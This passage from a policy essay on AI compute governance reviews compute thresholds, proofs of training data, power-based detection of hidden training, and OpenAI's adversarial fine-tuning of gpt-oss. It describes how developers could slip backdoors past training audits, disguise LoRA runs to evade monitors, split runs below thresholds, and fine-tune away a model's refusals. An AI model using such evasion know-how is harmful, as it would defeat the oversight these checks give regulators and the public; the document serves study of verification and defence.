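A cloud company could check that customer's identity without anyone looking inside a private computer. Banks already have to make such checks, and Sastry and colleagues discuss similar "Know Your Customer" rules for companies that rent out computing power, together with reports to regulators about large uses. Extending those rules to a $5 purchase would be costly, would still intrude on people's privacy, and would reveal who rented the chips but not what they did with them. These objections are serious, but they differ from the objection to surveilling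 personal computers, so someone could accept the fifth premise and still want some oversight of small rented jobs.

### Compute as a first filter

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist, asks whether bigger is always better in AI, and whether there is any amount of compute at which the risk from a model changes. If there isn't, a legal threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP has little scientific basis and may soon be out of date. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker then worked, likewise cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

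Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute is correlated with a model's prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and on how well society can defend itself. They disagree with Hooker mostly about what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use it as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth examining. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

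Compute works as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Other fields use similar filters. The United States Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though some of these may be harmless.

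*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that without compute thresholds to filter models, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would suffer most. Other filters have their own problems. For example, the number of people who use a model is known only after its release. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, also called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in comments to a California working group, and recommended combining them with tests of ability.

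This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a threshold has to measure risk accurately, but a weaker one to the worry about dangerous models that the filter lets through. Developers of harmless models above the threshold must run some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model below it may get no tests at all. How often that happens is an empirical question, which depends on whether dangerous abilities appear first in large runs and whether small amounts of compute add only a little ability. When OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, appeared, Transformer recognised part of the problem and suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model.

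A lower threshold would catch more of these models but would also cover more developers. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for this reason. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, and warned that smaller developers would bear the costs. Heim and Koessler had already noted that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it because they bring more small companies above it.

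In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts rated their agreement with 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but they were divided over what role training compute should play.

One alternative is to limit a property of the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Perplexity is closer to ability than compute is, because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently, so their per-token perplexities can't be compared directly. A perplexity limit would probably also miss a small fine-tuning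 job that removes a model's refusals, because the model can lose them without much change in how well it predicts text.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Shavit cites nuclear inspections as evidence that governments can control a technology's dangerous uses while allowing others. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, much as the same chips can train harmless and harmful models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries keep to peaceful uses. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, while 33 have nuclear power.

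Nuclear inspections are a fair example of a rule that may be worth having even though its coverage is incomplete. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first nuclear weapons after 1970. But how many other countries would have done the same without inspections is hard to know, so the total of nine nuclear-armed countries is not enough to judge how well inspections work.

The comparison is strongest for hardware. Sastry and colleagues also liken compute to uranium, because both are physical inputs that inspectors can count and track. Information is much harder to contain. They cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and say the history of nuclear technology shows the same difficulty.

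The comparison between AI compute and nuclear material is weaker for small quantities. A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, a minimum set by physics, so inspectors can overlook a few grams without much danger. Nobody has found a similar minimum for AI training. Better algorithms will reduce the compute needed to produce a dangerous model, and removing an existing model's safeguards already takes very little.

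The nuclear and AI cases differ most on base models. Uranium fuel for a power station resembles a base model in that anyone who has it has a head start, since making the fuel takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But fuel is a physical object, so a country that diverts some has less in its store, and inspectors can notice the loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many further copies as they like. The nuclear precedent therefore supports control over chips and over base models that developers keep private, but it offers no method for dealing with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

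## Checking a training record, and the small changes it misses

A rule on large training runs works only if somebody can check what happened in them. Under Shavit's chip-monitoring design, the developer hands over a record of each run, but the design doesn't include an efficient way to confirm that the record is true. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of that problem by examining how a developer could prove which data produced a model.

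### What the proof has to establish

A prover might train a model on a dataset that includes forbidden material, then declare a different dataset. Choi and colleagues define a Proof-of-Training-Data as a procedure in which the verifier accepts a true declaration and rejects a false one, each with a chance of error far below one half. This must hold even if the prover uses a great deal of computation to forge the proof.

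That last condition is stricter than the one in Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. Proof-of-Learning is meant for disputes over who owns a model, so it only has to defeat forgers who use less computation than the original training did. A developer hiding a forbidden dataset might be willing to use more. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the easier goal proved difficult, because later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation.

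In both methods, the prover gives the verifier a transcript of the run, which contains the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computation as all the developers combined. The repeated run would also not match the original exactly, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware produce slightly different weights in otherwise identical runs.

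### Three ways to test a transcript

The most direct test is to repeat a piece of the run. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data that the prover declared for the next segment, and compares the resulting weights, Ŵᵢ, with the reported checkpoint, Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ × (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is the gap between the repeated and reported results, and the bottom is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If both versions moved 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The segment passes if the error is reliably below a tolerance, ε, which must be large enough to allow for the rounding differences.

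Retraining is too expensive to do for more than a few segments. For the rest, Choi and colleagues rely on an effect they had not seen documented before: a language model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on. They measure this for a piece of text d as

memorisation of d = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Loss is the model's prediction error, and held-out text is text the prover kept out of training. On average, memorisation of a data point d peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained d, then fades. An invented checkpoint does not show this pattern. The verifier can check for the pattern using only 1% of the data in each segment.

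The same measurements can reveal that a prover skipped some of the declared data. The verifier measures how much memorisation increases over a segment for many held-out texts, and sets a threshold that only the lowest tenth fall below. If the prover used all the declared data, far fewer than a tenth of the declared texts will fall below the threshold. If the prover skipped half of them, the skipped half will behave like held-out text, so at least a twentieth of the declared texts will fall below it. Dividing the share of declared texts below the threshold by a tenth gives an upper limit on the fraction the prover skipped.

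A prover could still try to construct a false transcript that leads to the right weights, for instance by starting from weights that are already close to the final ones, or by designing data that push the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the run's random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a short random number the prover chooses. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of one item produces a completely different order, which would not fit the memorisation pattern in the checkpoints.

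Not counting retraining, the memorisation and seed tests together take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the segment's data. Measuring loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓.

### What the GPT-2 experiment caught

Choi and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By the usual rule, this took about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1.6 times as much as the small job. With 18 segments of equal length, retraining one adds 5.6% of the original training compute to the check, so checking with little compute requires many more checkpoints.

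They then simulated several kinds of cheating. In one, they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, which would hide any data used earlier in the second run. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. In another, they smoothed over such a jump by averaging the weights on either side to make intermediate checkpoints. The validation loss looked normal, but the invented checkpoints failed the memorisation test. The skipped-data test could distinguish honest segments from those in which the prover had left out as little as 5% of the data.

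Undeclared additions were harder to find. In one test, Choi and colleagues added 5% of data (about 25 million tokens) from a different source, the code-sharing site GitHub, to a single segment. The memorisation test found nothing, because a verifier cannot measure how well a model remembers text that nobody has declared. However, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, which would lead a verifier to retrain it. The retrained weights clearly differed from the reported ones.

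These results come from small models. The memorisation effect was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. In the smallest model, the effect grew faint towards the end of training.

### Why a cheap check misses small changes

A verifier who replays only some of the steps in a training run may miss the ones that the prover altered. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the chance of selecting at least one altered step as 1 − (1 − c)^k, where c is the share of steps replayed and k is the number of steps altered.

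| Share of steps replayed | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | more than 99% |

Even if the verifier checks the right part of the record, it may miss a small change. If a few extra data points move the weights less than rounding differences do, the error stays within the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance would make the verifier reject honest provers.

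Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model saved 1,000 checkpoints while pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens, so that each segment between checkpoints covered 15 billion tokens. If the developer secretly added the small job's 10 million tokens to one segment, a verifier who retrained ten segments at random would have a 1% chance of picking that one. Even if the verifier did pick it, the added tokens would be only 0.07% of the segment, compared with the 5% that Choi and colleagues detected.

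They acknowledge this limit and aim to catch false declarations that involve a substantial share of the data. Their method does not detect small additions to the data or small direct changes to the weights. Either could be enough to insert a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Some attacks that would fail alone might also succeed in combination.

The method does not work for reinforcement learning either. The seed has to be computed from the data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of that data during training. The method therefore cannot check even a large reinforcement learning run, and this gap matters more as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

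Ordinary fine-tuning fits better because Choi and colleagues allow a developer to train on a series of datasets, with a new seed for each. The developer could therefore add a fine-tuning stage to the transcript of an earlier run. If the declared job is as small as the three-chip-hour one, the verifier can repeat all of it for about $5 instead of checking a sample.

### Closer checks since 2023

Later researchers have tried to catch smaller changes by checking more steps or by comparing the results more precisely.

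*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks every training step as it happens. After each step, an auditor repeats the update for only the last layers of the model and compares the result with the trainer's. This can be three times faster than the training step. In most of the models tested, the auditor could detect a batch in which about 10% of the examples were poisoned, meaning designed to insert a backdoor. For one model, an auditor who checked only the final layer could detect the poisoning only when it reached 50% of the batch, though checking a few more layers helped. An auditor could therefore notice a much smaller addition than in the GPT-2 experiment, but the check takes about 30% as much computation as training, instead of 1.3%. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method does not work well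 with LoRA, which usually leaves the last layers unchanged. The tests used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and did not include reinforcement learning.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) also replay a sample of the training, but they compare gradients, the calculated directions in which each weight should change, rather than the distance between weights. They argue that a change can shrink before it reaches the weights, and that a single distance can hide a large change to a few of them. They first measure how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips, then reject anything outside that range. In their tests, an attacker who knew the rules got past each of three earlier methods, including that of Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting, but never got past OVIG. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. It cannot detect changes too small to show up in the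 gradients.

Xia and colleagues also remove the rounding differences altogether for LoRA fine-tuning by making each calculation run in a fixed way, so any mismatch is evidence of a false record. On matching chips and software, they replayed 2,100 steps of training on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Fixing the calculations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. An auditor who checks only a sample of the steps can still miss false ones. If the auditor selects 10 steps out of 200, the chance of selecting at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five, and 41% if there are ten.

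Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual loss or unusually large updates. The most suspicious 15% of steps included nine of the 15 in which they had secretly raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, but only one of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. This approach therefore helps only with changes that make the loss unusual or the update unusually large.

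In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made exact replay possible on different kinds of hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its data, code, checkpoints and a hash of its state after every step. Anyone can repeat and check a step on an ordinary graphics card, and enough volunteers could together cover the whole run, which would also solve the sampling problem for small changes. But the training cost about five times as much as an optimised run, and few commercial developers would want to publish all their data.

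*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a compromise that takes less computation. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights at every step, links each fingerprint to the previous one, and replays about 1% of the steps. This slowed training by at most 19% for models with up to 2 billion parameters. The software reliably detected undeclared additions in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, which the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues missed. However, Liu and Sharma spread these additions evenly over the run. If a trainer altered only a few steps, replaying 1% would usually miss them. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that makes the record.

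A developer could in principle use cryptography to prove every training step without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning with small added components the natural starting point, since most of the model stays fixed. Proving full training this way is too slow to be practical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. They propose testing the finished model instead. The developer first commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well those weights perform on them. The auditor learns how the model performs on those texts, but not how it was trained.

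Most of these methods are research prototypes. Ansari judged that proofs of training still need research and development before inspectors could use them to verify a treaty.

### Changes made after the record closes

Even a perfect check of the training transcript applies only to the final weights. The protocol of Choi and colleagues first confirms that the last checkpoint matches the model the prover has presented. If someone fine-tunes a copy the next day, the transcript is still true of the original but no longer fully describes the model in use. A small fine-tuning job could therefore remove the refusals of a fully certified model without making any statement in its record false.

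A cryptographic hash can show that such a change has happened. The verifier computes a hash of the certified weights and later compares it with a hash of the model in use. If even one weight differs, the hashes will not match, so this comparison catches changes that chip monitoring and segment retraining would both miss.

A mismatched hash does not show what has changed. Both rounding the weights to save memory and removing the model's safeguards alter the hash, so the verifier would have to ask for an explanation or test the new version. A matching hash is also limited evidence, because it does not show that the training was honest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning done by outside companies, uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored records, and repeats parts of the computation to confirm that the training was honest. The verifier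 must also compare everything that affects the model's behaviour, including any separate LoRA file.

More sophisticated fingerprints can link a finished model to its training record. Liu and Sharma's software rejects final weights that do not appear in the record. Liu and Sharma also tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model after honest training while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint revealed the change in every altered version they reported.

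All these comparisons require access to the weights in use. When a company runs a model on its own servers, users see only the answers, and an inspector who receives a copy of the certified weights cannot be sure that the servers are running the same version. Reuel and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to track models that developers update frequently. One possible solution is secure hardware that reports which program and weights it is running. Another is a cryptographic proof that an answer came from the certified weights, but such proofs still take too much computation for routine use with large models.

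Access is even harder to get when the verifier has never heard of the altered copy's owner. Choi and colleagues note that their protocol cannot detect a model that nobody has disclosed. They compare the protocol to inspections under the New START treaty, in which the United States and Russia examined each other's declared nuclear launchers. They contrast it with the monitoring of uranium enrichment, which can reveal a weapons programme while it is still under way.

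## Recognising fine-tuning from a chip's power use

Inspectors can check a training record only if the developer hands one over. Without a record, they can still measure the electricity a chip draws, which changes with its workload. Two studies in 2026 tested whether those changes reveal that a chip is training a model. One used a sensor outside the chip, and the other used readings from the chip itself.

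### How a weight update shows up in the current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran in four ways: inference (using the model without changing it), full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a form of training that processes several batches of text before each weight update. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle.

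A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, first sorted recordings into AI work and other work, then sorted the AI work into training and inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in those examples. Always choosing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

Training is easiest to recognise by the weight update, which ends each training step and has no counterpart in inference. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the speed of the chip's memory to limit the update, which would explain why the current drops briefly during it and fluctuates in a different pattern. Almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so a much slower sensor would work nearly as well. Accuracy was still about 95% when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

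### Readings from the chip itself

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Nvidia chips already report these readings, so they needed no probe. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the newest data-centre chips. Their classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy.

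A detector has to follow the readings over time, because readings from a single moment can mislead. In 101 of 286 non-training setups, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic was within the range for training. The pattern over time also seems to carry over between models. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that a detector built only from Llama training runs recognised the training of Qwen models, a separate family.

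Rahman and Tajdari think the energy that training uses will always help the detector. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token and inference only 2, so processing a token takes about three times as much energy in training. An operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but cannot train without it. This is a good reason to expect training to leave some trace, but an inspector who does not know how many tokens a chip has processed cannot tell from total energy whether it did a little training or a lot of inference.

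The false-positive rate was 3.06%, so 10,000 half-minute readings from chips that were not training would produce about 300 false alarms. A regulator would therefore probably want several alarms in a row before sending an inspector.

The built-in readings are most useful to a cloud company, which controls its machines and can trust the readings from a customer's job. An owner who wants to deceive a regulator could falsify them, so for that case Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware, which still has to be built. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids the problem because it belongs to the inspector, but someone has to install it on the owner's premises and probably watch over it continuously.

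### When the operator tries to hide training

Both studies also tested cases in which an operator disguises training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings with four kinds of disguise, one of which used LoRA. They compared a classifier trained only on ordinary recordings with one also trained on the three disguises it was not being tested on. The ranges below are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

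| Training to recognise | Classifier that had seen no disguises | Classifier that had seen the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% |
| Three disguises without LoRA | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Disguised LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Disguised LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Full fine-tuning is therefore recognisable even when the operator tries to hide it, at least on this chip. LoRA is harder to recognise because it changes few weights, so each update is short. The classifier summarises all five seconds at once, so a short update hardly affects its result. The added rule looks for the update itself, which appears as a brief, deep dip in the current with mostly low-frequency content. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings. The rule did cause some false alarms when they set the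 threshold on one part of those recordings and tested it on the rest.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also did worst on hidden LoRA. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, when the operator could study the classifier's inner workings, it caught only 42.6% of hidden LoRA training before it was trained on examples of that disguise, and all of it afterwards. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which have to exchange data in a recognisable way. That is encouraging for detecting fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model, which is too big for one H100, but LoRA was not among the disguises they tried on several chips.

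Hiding the training also slowed it by 28% to 69% compared with full fine-tuning in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Even at the worst slowdown, the small job would take about ten chip-hours instead of three and cost less than $20, so the delay would hardly matter to someone running it. If the same slowdown applied to the large job, it would take about 4.6 million chip-hours instead of 1.4 million, adding more than $5 million at the same hourly price. The added cost therefore discourages hiding large jobs much more than small ones.

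These detectors may also work less well outside the conditions they were built in. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from another H200 setup, with a much smaller model. One caught all three hidden training runs but also flagged every recording in which the model was reading users' prompts. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

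Kimpson's own approach needs no examples of training. Inspectors record the chip's current during the work the operator has declared, and the monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was running declared inference for only half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The tests did not include the kind of hidden LoRA that had defeated the earlier detectors. The method also depends on an honest and complete reference recording, so Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness it and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves.

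### What a detected job leaves unknown

Even if a cloud company correctly detects the small job, the detectors' measurements aren't meant to show whether its 10 million tokens were medical questions and answers or examples that train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage, because customers can keep their data and weights private. But the company would then have to ask the customer what the job was for, or test the resulting model.

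Most fine-tuning is legal and ordinary, so detecting it is rarely evidence of a violation. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted to non-AI work and to a training run that discarded every weight update, leaving the model unchanged. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues more generally that a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, is weak evidence of whether a developer is complying with an agreement.

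Power is also a poor measure of how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to show that, in the worst case, a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work as large as the chip's whole declared capacity, because the energy needed for one operation varies too much with the type of calculation. With further restrictions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the most work that could be hidden fell to about 6% of capacity. An inspector could therefore be confident that a chip was training a model without knowing whether the run had passed a compute threshold.

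### Adding up the parts of a split run

A cloud company can also have the opposite problem, when many modest jobs are parts of one large run. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities. They propose adding up each customer's jobs across accounts and cloud companies.

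Each company first checks a job's total compute, its speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data, each against its own threshold. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. A second program then goes through every period in which the customer was active and adds up the jobs that ran one after another, along with simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total compute or overall speed is too high, somebody investigates. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest counting jobs from 10^24 FLOP upwards, so that the sum includes parts of a run that are each well below the limit.

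The method can still work when customers disguise a job, because disguises can add activity but cannot reduce the compute or communication the job needs. False alarms are also tolerable, since few customers can afford a run of this size. But the method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host such a run, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. When Seferis and Fist wrote, such reporting was only partly in place. They tested the method by reasoning through scenarios, without data from a cloud company.

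Its main technical weakness is training that needs very little communication between sites. Seferis and Fist thought such training was unproven for the largest models. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that it has advanced enough to challenge existing thresholds. He recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and protecting whistleblowers, as well as monitoring large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if developers can pool small clusters, inspectors have to monitor those clusters too.

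The large job is just big enough to be included in Seferis and Fist's sum. A customer would have to run the small job about 240,000 times to use as much compute as the large one. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method does not address the cheap removal of safeguards from open-weight models, and say that removing them should ideally cost about as much as training the model.

### Physics and coverage

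Physics explains only part of the gap. The small job lasts long enough for a probe on the right chip to make more than 2,000 five-second recordings, whereas Shavit's chip firmware would log a fingerprint from only about one such job in 80. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier even recognised undisguised training on a laptop's graphics chip. They note that proposed rules generally leave out consumer hardware, and Shavit's objection to monitoring personal computers is a reason to continue leaving it out.

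The physical limits are that LoRA leaves a faint signal and that power readings do not show what a model is learning. Reinforcement learning may add another, because much of a large reinforcement learning job would consist of generating text, as chips also do during inference. Neither of the two main studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. Ansari warns that the boundary between training and inference may become less reliable for governance as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

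The rest of the gap comes from where the sensors are. A single meter for a whole data centre is easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it is less sensitive to small jobs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of large training runs when the operator was not hiding them. Their simulated data centre also ran four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together had a tenth of the peak power. The researchers treated all eight as background noise.

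Inspectors could look for undeclared chips from even further away, using data from the electricity grid. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, found that a group of 16 H100s on its own electricity meter would usually stand out, because it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night. At the same power per chip, the large job, which runs on 2,000 chips for a month, would draw about 3 megawatts, as much as 2,700 American households. The small job would use about 5 kilowatt-hours in total, which an average household uses in four hours.

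## What fine-tuning can do to a released model: OpenAI's 2025 test

A small fine-tuning job can go undetected by chip logs, training records and power meters. How much that matters depends on what the job can do to a capable model whose weights are public. In August 2025 OpenAI published an unusually direct test of this, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing its two gpt-oss models, the company had fine-tuned the larger one to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

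### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, about half as many as the original training run of the 70-billion-parameter model used.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what existing open-weight models could do. It left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because it judged the model far from High there and thought extra fine-tuning would not change that.

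Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend between $1 million and $10 million on chip time, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. They do not say how much compute they used. At the $1.80 an hour assumed earlier, $1 million buys about 560,000 H100-hours, a quarter of what gpt-oss-120b took to train. The large job would cost about $2.5 million, so it also fits the budget. This attacker therefore has far more money than someone running the small job.

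OpenAI used two kinds of extra reinforcement learning. The first rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse. The second aimed to make the model more capable. For biology, it practised answering specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

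### The scores and the decision to release

Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
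| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The first row mostly reflects refusals. The released model scores zero on those questions because it declines to answer them. The one-point lead over o3 means little, since o3 is ahead on that test as well in OpenAI's model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

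Cybersecurity training achieved much less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused in these tests, so training could not raise scores by removing refusals. Most of its failures were general problems, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four points.

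OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned model. OpenAI released the original model's weights, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to that decision.

### What such a test can bound

Strictly, the test gives a minimum for the worst case, though the study's title refers to the worst case itself. Others with the same means could match any score that OpenAI reached, and a better attempt might score higher. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the results reported there are probably lower bounds on the model's ability.

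Treating the scores as an upper limit means assuming that OpenAI was better at fine-tuning than any likely attacker. That was reasonable in August 2025, since the company used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. It becomes less reasonable with time, because the released weights stay the same while attackers gain better training methods, cheaper chips and stronger models to learn from.

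Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they might have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did no further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original data. They have some evidence that restoring those documents would add little. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

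METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation, which OpenAI only partly addressed, was to state clearly what would make a model High. The company told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compares with o3, but not how far either is from the High threshold. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account.

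The test did not cover better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes, then releases the new weights for others to build on. Each step could be legal, and the last person to modify the model might need to do only a little more fine-tuning.

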